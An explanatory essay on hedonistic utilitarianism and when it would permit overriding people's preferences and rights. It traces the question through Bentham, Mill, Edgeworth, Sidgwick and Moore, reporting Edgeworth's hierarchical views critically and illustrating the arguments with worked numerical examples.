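# Hedonistic utilitarianism and the overriding of human preferences and rights

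## What hedonistic utilitarianism claims about pleasure, preferences and rights

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering, counting all sentient beings equally. Jeremy Bentham first stated it systematically in 1789. It differs from everyday morality mostly in giving no intrinsic value to a person's wishes, consent or rights. They matter only insofar as they change how someone feels, now or later. So the right act could, in principle, be one that nearly everyone it affects has refused.

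That conclusion rests on several claims which critics and defenders alike tend to run together. The classical doctrine contains eleven of them by the count in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, and most pairs of the eleven are logically independent, so a person can accept some and refuse others. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, makes do with four principles, and Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, use three. For the question of when one may override people, these are the ones to keep apart:

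- Hedonism is a claim about what is good. A life goes well only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. If nothing is good except lives going well, then pleasure is the only thing good in itself.
- Additivity is a claim about how goods combine. The pleasures and pains of different beings at different times lie on one scale, and the better outcome is the one with the larger sum.
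- Maximisation is a claim about what to do. One ought to bring about the outcome with the largest sum, even against the will of the people concerned. A weaker version holds only that one may, and the weaker version is already enough to permit overriding a refusal.

### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers use "welfare" or "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

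Hedonism about welfare holds that only pleasant experience is good in itself for anyone, and only unpleasant experience is bad in itself. Pleasure here includes absorption in a novel and relief at good news as well as the enjoyment of food and sex. Money, health, knowledge and freedom are good as means to pleasure. This view differs from psychological hedonism, the claim that people only ever pursue pleasure. Someone who knowingly turns down a more pleasant life poses a difficulty for psychological hedonism, but not for hedonism about welfare, which allows that people may want things that are bad for them.

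Desire theories hold that a person's welfare consists in getting what they want. Broome points out that a desire can be satisfied without giving anyone a feeling of satisfaction. For example, parents may want their children to prosper after the parents' own deaths. If the children do prosper, the desire is satisfied, but the parents feel nothing. Objective-list theories count several things, commonly friendship, knowledge and achievement alongside pleasure, as good for a person whether or not that person wants them. An objective-list theorist, like a hedonist, can therefore conclude that people are mistaken about their own good.

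How far hedonism differs from the desire theory depends partly on what pleasure is, which philosophers have not settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* divides accounts of pleasure into two families. The first holds that all pleasures share a felt quality. The standing objection is that they do not seem to. Fred Feldman describes a man on a beach who enjoys the smell of salt air and the warmth of the sun on his skin, but finds nothing alike in the two sensations. The second family holds that an experience is a pleasure because of the subject's attitude to it. Chris Heathwood, for example, defines a sensory pleasure as a sensation that a person believes they are having and wants to be having. This definition includes desires about one's present experience, but not desires about other things, such as one's children or who decides what happens to one's body.

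Preference utilitarianism keeps additivity and maximisation but replaces hedonism with a desire theory, so one should maximise the satisfaction of what beings want, whether or not it gives them pleasure. The usual difficulty is that some wants are poor guides to what is good for people. A man may want to drink a glass of liquid that he thinks is beer but is actually acid. Most preference utilitarians therefore count the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This helps with cases like the acid, but it also lets preference utilitarians set aside what people actually say they want.

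### The sum

Total hedonic welfare, the balance of pleasure over suffering across all beings, can be written as

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_{a_i}^{b_i} h_i(t)\,dt$$

Here *i* indexes beings, and *N* is the number of beings who ever exist. Each being's capacity to feel begins at time *a* and ends at time *b*. The function *h* gives the being's hedonic level at time *t*, which is positive when experience is on balance pleasant, negative when it is unpleasant, and zero when it is neither. The integral is the area under that curve, so it depends on both intensity and duration, and the summation adds the areas for all beings. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote much the same total as a triple integral over individuals, instants and increments of pleasure. He stated as an axiom that a given amount of one being's pleasure equals some amount of another's, and proposed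 the just-noticeable increment as the common unit.

The formula assumes a good deal about measurement. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, worked out what it takes for a single person:

- There is a neutral point, and adding a stretch of neutral experience to an episode leaves its total unchanged.
- Raising the level at any moment never lowers the total.
- If one stretch of experience is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after it.

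These three axioms hold if and only if the total ranks episodes by the integral of some increasing function of the momentary hedonic level, with neutral fixed at zero. Integrating the level itself also requires a scale on which equal differences mean the same thing, so that going from 2 to 3 is as large a gain as going from 7 to 8. The timing of an experience makes no difference to its value. Because the third axiom concerns hedonic levels rather than activities, it is consistent with a strenuous walk being worse after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. The tennis has already lowered the hedonic level of the walk.

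Summing pleasure and pain across people, rather than for one person, also requires that one person's rating of 6 represent the same amount as another's. Kahneman and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this, because people's reports of pain and pleasure rise with the stimulus in similar ways. Broome reports that most modern authors find it implausible that pleasure and pain are simple quantities comparable between people. Preference utilitarians have as much difficulty comparing people, and perhaps more, because a person's choices reveal which of two things they prefer but not whether that preference is stronger than someone else's.

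People sometimes prefer the option with more total pain, even when only pain is at stake. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have relied on memory, which gives great weight to the worst and final moments and almost none to duration. This does not show that people value something other than less pain. Participants who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always picked the short one, and a preference utilitarian can say that this informed preference is the one that counts.

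The formula ignores who gets the pleasure. Edgeworth accepted that people with more capacity for pleasure should receive more of the means to it, and he thought this capacity rises with evolution. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs how he built this ranking of people by capacity into his mathematics. Later utilitarian economists argued that equality maximises the sum, since an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Broome calls this a bad argument because it assumes that everyone turns wealth into welfare at the same rate.

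The formula also leaves *N* open. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, including the welfare of beings who would not otherwise exist. A thousand people at level 8 for ten years make 80,000 units, and two thousand at level 5 for the same ten years make 100,000, so the total view favours the larger, less happy population. Broome objects that adding people raises the total without making anybody better off, which is odd for a doctrine that began as concern for people's welfare. People persuaded by this objection often adopt a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, and failing to create a happy being wrongs nobody. Someone who holds that view can still add up welfare when the same people exist in both outcomes.

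### From the best outcome to the right act

Additivity ranks outcomes, but it does not by itself imply that anyone may do whatever produces the best one. Utilitarians disagree about how to get from ranking outcomes to judging acts. Direct utilitarians judge each act by its own results, while rule utilitarians judge acts by the rules that would have the best results.

Broome gives the example of a prisoner whom the police know to be innocent but the public believes guilty. If he goes unpunished, there will be deadly riots. A direct utilitarian must say that punishing him is right if it prevents more harm than it causes. A rule utilitarian can say that a society with firm rules of justice is happier than one without them, even if it has occasional riots, and that the police act rightly only if they follow the rules.

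In practice the two views are closer than this suggests. Few direct utilitarians think anyone should calculate before each act. Bentham did not expect it, and most of his successors treat the sum as the standard that makes acts right, not as a method of deciding. A direct utilitarian may well favour strict laws on consent, teach children to respect them, and distrust officials who claim to have found an exception. The two views still differ over real exceptions, where the direct utilitarian holds that it is right to break a good rule because doing so would do more good than keeping it.

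### A compulsory treatment

Suppose a thousand people will live at hedonic level 6 for the next ten years. A treatment would raise each of them to level 8 but would cause each person a one-off unit of distress. Nine hundred refuse it. The government can do nothing, treat the hundred volunteers, or treat everyone by force.

| Policy | People treated | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 60,000 |
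| Volunteers only | 100 | 61,900 |
| Compulsory treatment | 1,000 | 79,000 |

A hedonistic utilitarian who judges acts directly, and who accepts these figures as complete, must favour compulsion. The refusals could enter the formula only through *h*, which already includes the distress. *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (Ng, 1990) defends the general position that utilitarians should follow people's welfare where it diverges from their preferences.

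The figures are unlikely to be complete, though, and consent and liberty matter here as means to pleasure. Each refuser stands to gain 19 units, a little under two points on the scale for the whole decade. If compulsion left them with fear or resentment that outweighed this gain, the hedonist would side with them. The planners may also be wrong about the treatment. If it either lifts a person to 8 or backfires and drops them to 4, forcing it on someone raises their expected pleasure only when the chance of success is above 52.5 per cent, and nine hundred refusals are some evidence about that chance. These reasons are serious, and probably decisive in most real cases, but they depend on consequences, so better technology or information could remove them.

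A preference utilitarian would treat the volunteers and leave the rest alone, since that gives everyone what they want for themselves. If the only options are to treat everyone or no one, they would choose compulsion only if the hundred want it, on average, more than nine times as strongly as the nine hundred oppose it. Economists who doubt that anyone can compare such strengths often use the Pareto principle instead, which ranks one outcome above another only if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. It cannot rank compulsion against doing nothing here, because some people prefer each.

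A preference utilitarian might not always answer "no." The nine hundred may be refusing because of a false belief about the treatment, and might prefer to accept it if they were informed. The treatment might also make them glad to have had it, and then the answer depends on whether to count preferences that the treatment creates. Some of the hundred may want their neighbours treated too. Sen and Williams raise a similar problem with a man who would rather not read a certain book but wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it. They deny that the greater strength of his second desire makes it more important, since it concerns her reading and not his.

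A defender of rights also says no, but for a different reason. They treat each refusal as a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to a person that holds even when breaking it would do more good. They can accept every number in the table. They can even be hedonists about welfare, agree that all nine hundred are making their own lives worse and that the outcome with 79,000 units is the best of the three, and still hold that nobody may bring it about by force. They reject maximisation, whereas the preference utilitarian keeps maximisation and rejects hedonism. So if only four hundred refuse, six hundred want everyone treated, and all feel equally strongly, the preference utilitarian switches sides in the all-or-nothing case, while the defender of rights still says no.

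The argument has so far depended little on additivity across people, because by the hedonist's measure every individual comes out ahead. It depends on additivity if the same 1,000 units of distress fall on just ten people, 100 units each. The total is still 79,000, but those ten now end the decade at minus 20 instead of 60, and the case for compulsion requires that the gains of the other 990 outweigh their losses. A hedonist who denies that one person's gain can make up for another's loss has grounds to reject compulsion here, even without believing in rights.

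## From Bentham to Sidgwick: liberty and rights as means to pleasure, 1780–1907

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), who trained as a lawyer, wanted a test for deciding which laws to keep. In an anonymous pamphlet of 1776 he stated as a "fundamental axiom" that the greatest happiness of the greatest number is the measure of right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* adds that he thought the obligation to serve the general happiness "paramount to and inclusive of every other". Liberty and legal rights could therefore be justified only by their effects on happiness. The utilitarians who followed him over the next century mostly accepted this, but they disagreed about how much protection it left for liberty and rights.

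### Bentham's calculus

Bentham explains how to measure pleasures and pains in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he had in print by 1780 but did not publish until 1789. He writes that a legislator needs to measure them because he aims to produce pleasure and avoid pain, and because he governs by using both, as reward and punishment.

Four of Bentham's seven dimensions describe a pleasure or pain by itself: its intensity, duration, certainty, and "propinquity", or nearness in time. Fecundity and purity, strictly speaking, describe the act that causes the feeling. An act's pleasure is fecund if more pleasures are likely to follow it, and pure if pains are unlikely to follow it. The last dimension, extent, is the number of people the act affects.

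Suppose a man is thinking of spending the evening drinking and singing at home. Bentham gives no units, but say the man is certain to enjoy himself at an intensity of 4 for three hours, which makes 12. He has a one-in-five chance of learning songs that will give him another 10 units later, so fecundity adds 2. He also has an even chance of a hangover of intensity 3 lasting six hours, so impurity takes away 9. The balance for him is plus 5. Bentham then repeats the account for everyone else concerned. If two neighbours each lie awake for four hours, suffering at an intensity of 1, the total for all three people is minus 3.

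The example multiplies the size of each feeling by its probability, which seems the natural reading, although Bentham gives no rule for combining the dimensions. Nearness fits less well because, if it counts in its own right, a pleasure next year is worth less than the same pleasure tonight merely because it comes later. A legislator has reason to consider nearness, since a distant punishment deters less than an immediate one, but it makes little sense as a measure of how good a pleasure is. Edgeworth's total leaves it out and uses only number, duration and degree.

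### Consent as evidence

Bentham thought the calculus described what sensible people already do. Buyers value an estate in land by how long they will hold it, how sure they are of getting it, and how soon they will get it. They ignore the intensity of the pleasure it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with the land. Anyone who wants to run another person's life faces the same difficulty, because an official can look up the length of a lease but cannot see how much the tenant enjoys the garden.

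Bentham therefore usually left people to judge their own pleasure. In a later chapter of the same book, he lists acts that the law should not punish, including those to which the person affected has consented. He argues that consent, if it is free and fairly obtained, is the best available proof that the act did that person no immediate harm on the whole, because nobody else is so good a judge of what pleases or displeases him. Fraud or immaturity can make this evidence unreliable, and better evidence could in principle outweigh it. Bentham also considered the harm done by enforcement. He thought a legislator who tried to stamp out drunkenness by punishment would cause vastly more suffering than drunkenness does.

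Bentham spent part of 1787 in White Russia, now Belarus, where he wrote two sets of letters that seem at odds. In one, he attacked legal limits on interest rates, arguing that a sane adult who acts freely and with his eyes open should not be stopped for his own good from borrowing on whatever terms he likes. The other set was *Panopticon*, his plan for a building in which an inspector could watch every inmate from the centre. In one of these letters, he proposed schools on this design and raised the worry that children under constant watch would grow up as soldiers or monks, or even as machines in human shape. He replied that the only question was whether the discipline would increase happiness: "call them machines: so they were but happy ones, I should not care."

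Bentham's tone is playful, and he adds that whoever founds such a school had better be "very sure of the master". Still, the remark is consistent with his defence of the borrower, who keeps his liberty because he knows his own pleasure better than Parliament does. A child lacks that knowledge, and if the schooling really does make him happy, then on Bentham's theory he loses nothing by someone else having designed his character.

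### Natural rights

The French revolutionaries declared liberty, property, security and resistance to oppression to be natural and "imprescriptible" rights, which no government can cancel. In *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights*, Bentham replied that there are no rights until a government exists to enforce them. People who live without government have good reason to wish for rights, but a reason to wish for a right is not a right, just as "hunger is not bread". He therefore called natural rights "simple nonsense" and imprescriptible natural rights "nonsense upon stilts".

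He still thought the law should grant rights, keeping each one for as long as it benefits society on the whole and abolishing it when that would be better. To judge this, he argued, one has to describe the particular right exactly, along with the time and circumstances, and "liberty" and "property" are too vague for that. He also thought the declaration dangerous, because it invited people to revolt whenever they believed the government had violated a right, and because it bound all later generations to the judgement of one assembly.

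According to *Jeremy Bentham's 'Nonsense upon Stilts'* (Schofield 2003), Bentham's fundamental argument is that natural rights have no basis in reality, except as expressions of what the people proclaiming them want. This argument may also count against Bentham's own principle, since no parliament enacted the obligation to serve the general happiness, yet he held that it binds every parliament. A defender of natural rights can ask why this obligation can exist before the law if natural rights cannot. Perhaps Bentham's best answer is that people can check a claim about happiness against how those affected fare, whereas two people who disagree about a natural right have nothing to check. That is a reason for legislators to prefer happiness as a guide, but it does not show that natural rights are nonsense.

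### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), whose father was a close ally of Bentham, tried to fix two problems in the theory. The first was that it seemed to rank a contented idler above a troubled thinker, which led critics to call it a doctrine fit for pigs. Earlier utilitarians had answered in Bentham's terms, saying that the pleasures of the mind last longer, cost less and are safer. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill accepted that answer but thought there was a stronger one, that some pleasures are better in kind.

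Mill's test of whether one pleasure is higher than another is the preference of people who have experienced both. A pleasure is higher if all or nearly all of them prefer it, even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill concluded that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Readers sometimes overstate the contrast with Bentham. Mill was paraphrasing Bentham, not quoting him, in the well-known line that push-pin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if the quantity of pleasure is equal.

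Whether Mill remains a hedonist depends on why the judges prefer what they do. They may find philosophy more pleasant overall, in which case higher quality is just greater quantity and Bentham's scale needed no revision. Or they may find philosophy less pleasant but choose it because a life without it would be beneath them. Mill himself mentions a sense of dignity, and people who choose on that ground seem to value something besides pleasure. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher whose *Methods of Ethics* went through seven editions between 1874 and 1907, argued that people who choose a less pleasant state of mind are really choosing its later effects or something outside the mind, such as truth or freedom.

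Mill's defenders can say that only pleasures are good, but that how good a pleasure is depends on its kind as well as its amount. This view is coherent and still hedonist about what is good, but it makes pleasures harder to add up. If no quantity of a lower pleasure can match a higher one, pleasures no longer lie on a single scale. One would have to add up the higher pleasures first and use the lower ones only to break ties, so one person's hour with a poem would outrank any number of good dinners for any number of people. On a milder version, higher pleasures count for more, perhaps five times as much. All pleasures can then be added together, but their weights come from the judges' preferences, which moves Mill some way towards preference utilitarianism.

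### Mill's liberty principle

Under Mill's doctrine of higher pleasures, experienced judges can claim to know other people's good better than those people do. But Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. He held that a man's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not a sufficient reason to compel him. This principle forbids treating the nine hundred people in the earlier example against their will, because their refusal harms nobody else.

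Mill said that he would not rely on any idea of abstract right, and that utility was his final appeal. Most of his reasons for protecting liberty fit hedonism. He argued that a person usually cares most about his own life and knows it best, and that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it tends to interfere wrongly. He also argued that people find out how to live well by trying different ways of living, and that others can learn from the results.

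These considerations support a strong presumption against coercion, but Mill wanted a ban. To justify one, he must also claim that officials who were free to make exceptions would make so many bad ones that an absolute rule produces more happiness. This may well be true, but it depends on how reliable officials are, and the claim would weaken if they became better at predicting what makes people happy. Mill also called individuality one of the elements of well-being. If he meant that choosing for oneself is good apart from how it feels, the ban is easier to defend, but he has again abandoned hedonism.

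Sidgwick pressed this weakness, without naming Mill. Everyone agrees that one may coerce young children and the insane because they will be better off if others decide for them. Sidgwick did not find it self-evident that this reasoning excludes "the majority of mankind in the present state of their intellectual progress". He argued that the rule against coercion can apply only where people provide for themselves better than others would, so it is a secondary rule derived from the general aim of happiness. He considered freedom "an important source of happiness", but thought it could not be the foundation of law.

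Mill's own exceptions to his liberty principle support this view. He excluded children and whole societies that he called barbarous, where he considered despotism legitimate if it aimed at the people's improvement. He had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

Mill treated rights much as he treated liberty. He held that a person has a right to something when society ought to defend their possession of it, and that society ought to do so because it serves general utility. He gave rights exceptional weight because they protect security, without which people cannot count on enjoying anything else beyond the moment.

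### Edgeworth and the capacity for pleasure

Bentham and Mill hoped that counting everyone's pleasure equally would favour fairly equal treatment. Edgeworth's ranking of people by capacity pointed the other way. In his first book, published in 1877, he represented the pleasure of a being *s* as

$$\pi_s = k_s\,\bigl(f(y_s)-f(\beta_s)\bigr)$$

where *y* is the stimulus the being receives, *β* is the threshold at which pleasure begins, and *f* rises ever more slowly. The multiplier *k* is the being's capacity for pleasure. Edgeworth's example of a being with a low *k*, as Baccini reports, was Mr Pongo, a gorilla then famous, whom sound utilitarianism had never meant "to count for one".

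In 1879 Edgeworth defined capacity more carefully. One person has more capacity than another if he gets more pleasure from any given amount of means, chiefly wealth, and also more from any given addition to that amount. Edgeworth imagined handing out the means a little at a time. Everyone first receives enough to bring him up to zero happiness. Further portions go to the most capable people in turn, until another portion would produce more pleasure in the next most capable group. People of equal capacity end up with equal shares, and those of greater capacity with more.

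Two people and a specific curve are enough to show how much more. Let each person's pleasure be his capacity *a* times the square root of his means *x*, and divide a fixed amount *X* between them:

$$\text{maximise}\quad a_1\sqrt{x_1}+a_2\sqrt{x_2}\qquad\text{with}\quad x_1+x_2=X$$

At the best division, moving a penny from one person to the other gains nothing, so the last penny must be worth the same to both:

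$$\frac{a_1}{2\sqrt{x_1}}=\frac{a_2}{2\sqrt{x_2}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{x_1}{x_2}=\frac{a_1^2}{a_2^2}$$

Each person's share is proportional to the square of his capacity for pleasure. If the capacities are 1 and 2, the less capable person gets 20 per cent. If they are 1 and 100, he gets about 0.01 per cent. The gain in total pleasure can be small. With 100 units to divide and capacities of 1 and 2, an equal split yields 21.2 units of pleasure and the best split yields 22.4. The total rises by about 5 per cent, while the less capable person loses more than a third of his pleasure.

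How unequal the shares are depends on how fast enjoyment tails off. With a logarithmic curve, the last penny is worth *a*/*x* to each person, where *a* is the person's capacity for pleasure and *x* is their share, so the shares are proportional to capacity. With a curve that flattens faster, such as −1/*x*, they are proportional to the square root of capacity. Adding a constant to keep pleasure above zero does not change the division.

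| Enjoyment rises with | Ratio of shares | Shares for capacities 1 and 2 | Shares for capacities 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | squared capacities | 20% and 80% | 0.01% and 99.99% |
| log x | capacities | 33% and 67% | 1% and 99% |
| −1/x | square roots of capacities | 41% and 59% | 9% and 91% |

Edgeworth assumed only that the curve flattens, so his argument shows that the more capable should get more, but not whether they should get slightly more or nearly everything. Settling that would require measuring pleasure. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment, but no such instrument existed. He made an exception for famine, when severe want is so painful that even people of unequal capacity should receive equal shares.

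The mathematics also doesn't determine who has the greater capacity for pleasure. Edgeworth relied on the social order he knew, and thought "supposed differences of capacity" gave some utilitarian support to the privileges of humans over animals, "civilised" people over "savage" people, and men over women, as well as to privileges of birth and talent. His evidence was thin. He cited a contemporary's impression that this capacity rises with evolution, and he responded to the objection that education causes the differences by appealing to what was then known about heredity.

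He concluded that the most advanced should get more than an equal share of education, and that votes might vary with capacity for happiness as well as with wisdom. People above some level of capacity should have as many children as possible and people below it none, although he wanted "the highest scientific certainty and political security" before anyone sacrificed the present generation to the future in this way. He allowed that society might sacrifice the happiness of some of the lower classes to that of the higher. But he also thought those most capable of work should do so much more of it that they would end up more tired than everyone else.

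Historians disagree about whether Edgeworth's theory was hierarchical from the start. Peter Newman, writing in 1987, thought that Edgeworth began with a benign theory of individual differences and then corrupted it with eugenics. Baccini replies that inequality was always part of the design. Edgeworth did reach milder conclusions in his 1877 book, among them that equal division was best between the "modern Aryan races". He also observed there that although a hundred philosophers would be happier than a hundred capuchin monkeys, the food for a hundred monkeys might not keep twenty philosophers alive.

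On either reading, Edgeworth's equations would favour the poor if poor people turned out to get more pleasure from each pound than rich people do. Even without his prejudices, his argument still implies that if a being had far more capacity for pleasure than anyone else, it should receive most of what there is to share. Later philosophers have discussed such beings, both imaginary and possible, as "utility monsters" and "super-beneficiaries".

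Edgeworth had no patience with rights, Baccini reports, and called them a "metaphysical incubus". But Edgeworth's 1881 book distinguishes acts done with the consent of the people affected, which he called contract, from acts done without it, which he called war. Where competition sets no definite price, he proposed that the parties settle on the terms with the greatest total utility. As Baccini points out, a self-interested person will refuse those terms if they leave him worse off than no deal. Edgeworth expected sympathy to grow as humanity evolved and to lead the parties to accept such terms. Until then, imposing them without consent would be war by his definition.

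### Sidgwick's case for hedonism

Sidgwick took more trouble than his predecessors to argue that only pleasure is good in itself. He argued mostly by elimination and did not rely on the claim that people always pursue pleasure, which he rejected. He began with bodily life. Its processes, considered purely as movements of matter, are neither good nor bad, so whatever is good in itself about living must lie in consciousness. Painful consciousness is not good, and if all life were like the worst parts of his own, he would think it bad to preserve it. Virtue does not make painful consciousness good either. A martyr may be right to endure torture for the sake of others, but a modern thinker would hardly claim that the hours of torture were good for him. This leaves "desirable consciousness", which Sidgwick identified with pleasure in a broad sense.

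Sidgwick saw that some people knowingly want something other than pleasure. His example is a man who prefers freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude because he hates having his will subject to someone else's, not because he expects freedom to feel better. Sidgwick adds that if the man later became convinced that freedom is an illusion, he would think his choice had been a mistake. This confirms that he wanted actual freedom and not the feeling of it.

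This looks like evidence against hedonism, but Sidgwick has two main replies. First, he says that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he borrows from Bishop Butler, we can justify the importance of things like knowledge, beauty and freedom only by what they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings. Second, he thinks common sense values these things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce, and that hardly anyone would still want a given degree of freedom if they were certain it did nothing for the general happiness. He suggests that people resist this conclusion partly because they associate the word "pleasure" with coarse enjoyments, and partly because those who think only of their own happiness tend not to achieve it. Finally, he can find no other standard for weighing truth, beauty and freedom against one another and against pain.

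Sidgwick's appeal to a cool hour rests on an intuition that, he concedes, "several cultivated persons" do not share. The match between what people value and what makes them happy is weak evidence for hedonism, because one would expect the same match if freedom and happiness were both good and usually went together. The lack of another common standard seems a more serious point. It would make a theory with several goods harder to apply, but that is no reason to think freedom has no value of its own.

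Sidgwick does give each person final authority, but only over how desirable a feeling is while he is having it. This is a more precise form of Bentham's view of people as the usual judges of their own pleasure. The authority does not cover feelings a person has not yet had, so the man who turns down luxurious servitude has not settled whether he would enjoy it.

### How many people, and how much to tell them

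Sidgwick also asked how many beings there should be, a question he thought many earlier utilitarians had overlooked. It followed from his view that the happiness of every sentient being counts, and counts the same whenever the being lives, although the distant future is less certain. He assumed that most human lives contain more pleasure than pain, and he judged the size of a population by its total happiness, not its average. Suppose an island could support 100 people at an average happiness of 10, 150 at 8, or 250 at 4. The average is highest with 100 people, but the totals are 1,000, 1,200 and 1,000, so Sidgwick would choose 150. He used equality of distribution only to break ties between equal totals, though he expected apparent ties to be common because the estimates are so rough.

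The total view also affects personal liberty. Sidgwick wrote that, from a utilitarian standpoint, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He still thought that individuals may choose celibacy because there is no danger that too many will, which makes their permission depend on other people continuing to want children.

This example led Sidgwick to the most controversial part of his theory. Some rules need to be observed generally but not universally, and a few people may do more good by breaking them, provided that others do not follow. Celibacy requires no secrecy, because knowing that one may remain celibate does not weaken anybody's wish to marry. But if everyone knew that lying was permissible, the feeling against it would decay, and people would stop following the rule. So an exception to a moral rule may be right only if few people hear of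 it. Sidgwick concluded that a utilitarian may rightly do and privately recommend something that it would be wrong to advocate openly, and may teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He applied the same reasoning to this conclusion, and published the view that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric".

Sidgwick expected justified secret exceptions to be very rare. A conscientious person could seldom be sure that one would do no harm, and concealment damages the habit of telling the truth. The problem would disappear in a society where everyone was an enlightened utilitarian, since nobody could count on others to follow rules that he was breaking himself.

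Even so, the doctrine weakens one of the hedonist's main protections for people who refuse. Much of the hedonist case against coercion rests on the fear and resentment it causes, but people do not resent interference they never discover. The philosopher Bernard Williams later condemned Sidgwick's position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In this picture, an enlightened few act on the theory and manage a population that lives by simpler rules. The few may miscalculate, as any government may, but the people they govern cannot challenge reasoning they do not know. A utilitarian can count this as a harm, perhaps a large one, because hidden mistakes tend to go uncorrected, but he cannot say it would still be wrong if the calculations were sound.

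*Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010) defends Sidgwick by accepting that, if consequences determine what is right, it will sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly or to advocate in public. The article argues that accepting this helps to explain why people should accept consequentialism even while they disapprove of some of what it implies. It leaves Williams's description largely unchallenged but denies that the description refutes the theory.

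## Early objections to pleasure as the only good, 1903–1973

G. E. Moore (1873–1958), who had heard Sidgwick lecture at Cambridge, wrote the most influential reply to his case for pleasure as the only good. Moore agreed that people ought to produce as much good as they can, but he thought the greatest goods were personal affection and the appreciation of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), others, including Hastings Rashdall and Franz Brentano, held similar views, but Moore presented them with unusual force.

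Moore still held that we should maximise the good, so his objection does not directly protect people who refuse something that would do them good. An official who agreed with Moore could still override them, for the sake of beauty as well as pleasure. But if anything besides pleasure is good in itself, someone whom the government has made happier by force may still have lost something good that hedonists do not count.

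### The life of an oyster

Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, borrows an argument from Plato's dialogue *Philebus*. Socrates is questioning Protarchus, who thinks that a life of the greatest pleasures would lack nothing. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If pleasure is the only good, a life with the greatest possible pleasure needs nothing else.
2. It would therefore be no worse without intelligence, memory, knowledge or true belief.
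3. But a person without these could not know that they were enjoying themselves, remember having done so, or expect to do so again.
4. That is the life of an oyster, and it is not desirable.
5. So pleasure is not the only good.

Moore concludes that people value the consciousness of pleasure and not pleasure by itself. A hedonist can reply that they always meant pleasure that someone feels. Moore largely concedes this and calls the practical importance of the correction "comparatively slight".

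Feeling pleasure is still different from knowing that one feels it, and the oyster may do the first without the second. In *Hedonism*, Heathwood (2013) points out that people who can remember, anticipate and appreciate their pleasures usually have much more pleasure in total. Someone who looks forward to a holiday, enjoys it and remembers it fondly gets pleasure from it at three different times. So people who prefer the human life may just be preferring the larger amount of pleasure. Moore could answer by supposing that the oyster's pleasure is intense enough to make the totals equal. Many people would still reject the oyster's life, and the hedonist would then have to say that they are making a mistake, perhaps because they cannot imagine such a life without imagining being bored by it.

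### Wholes and parts

By Sidgwick's elimination argument, looking at a beautiful view is not desirable in itself apart from the feelings that go with it, so the value must lie in the pleasure. Moore replied that this does not follow, because the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts:

$$V(\text{pleasure and contemplation together})\neq V(\text{pleasure})+V(\text{contemplation})$$

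Moore gives no numbers, but suppose contemplating the view without pleasure is worth 0 and the pleasure without the view is worth 1. Sidgwick would value enjoying the view at 1. On Moore's principle of organic unities, it might be worth 50. In Moore's own example, a beautiful object nobody sees has little or no value, and merely being conscious of something often has little value, yet being conscious of a beautiful object is very good.

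The principle only blocks Sidgwick's inference, so Moore relied on a test of isolation to show that hedonism is false. He noticed that Sidgwick had considered contemplation without pleasure but never pleasure alone. Moore therefore asked whether it would be a very good thing if consciousness of pleasure existed in the greatest quantities and nothing else existed, and he had no doubt that it would not. This scenario is close to what later writers call hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He also imagined a heaven without beauty or affection, in which people got the greatest possible pleasure from endless "bestiality". Sidgwick would have to say that all human effort should go towards bringing it about.

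One of hedonists' two main replies, which Heathwood describes, is that people tend to mistake reliable means for ends. If art and friendship have nearly always brought us pleasure, we may come to think them good in themselves, and then a world without them will seem worthless however pleasant it is. This could be true, but it explains the intuition only if hedonism has independent support, because people would have the same intuition if art and friendship really were good in themselves.

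The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart gave the second reply in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). He complained that organic unities destroy what is utilitarian about Moore's theory. If someone thinks it wrong to break a promise even when breaking it would have slightly better results, Moore can reach the same verdict by assigning enough value to the whole formed by making a promise and keeping it. This seems a fair complaint about how easily the principle can fit any verdict, but it does not show that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

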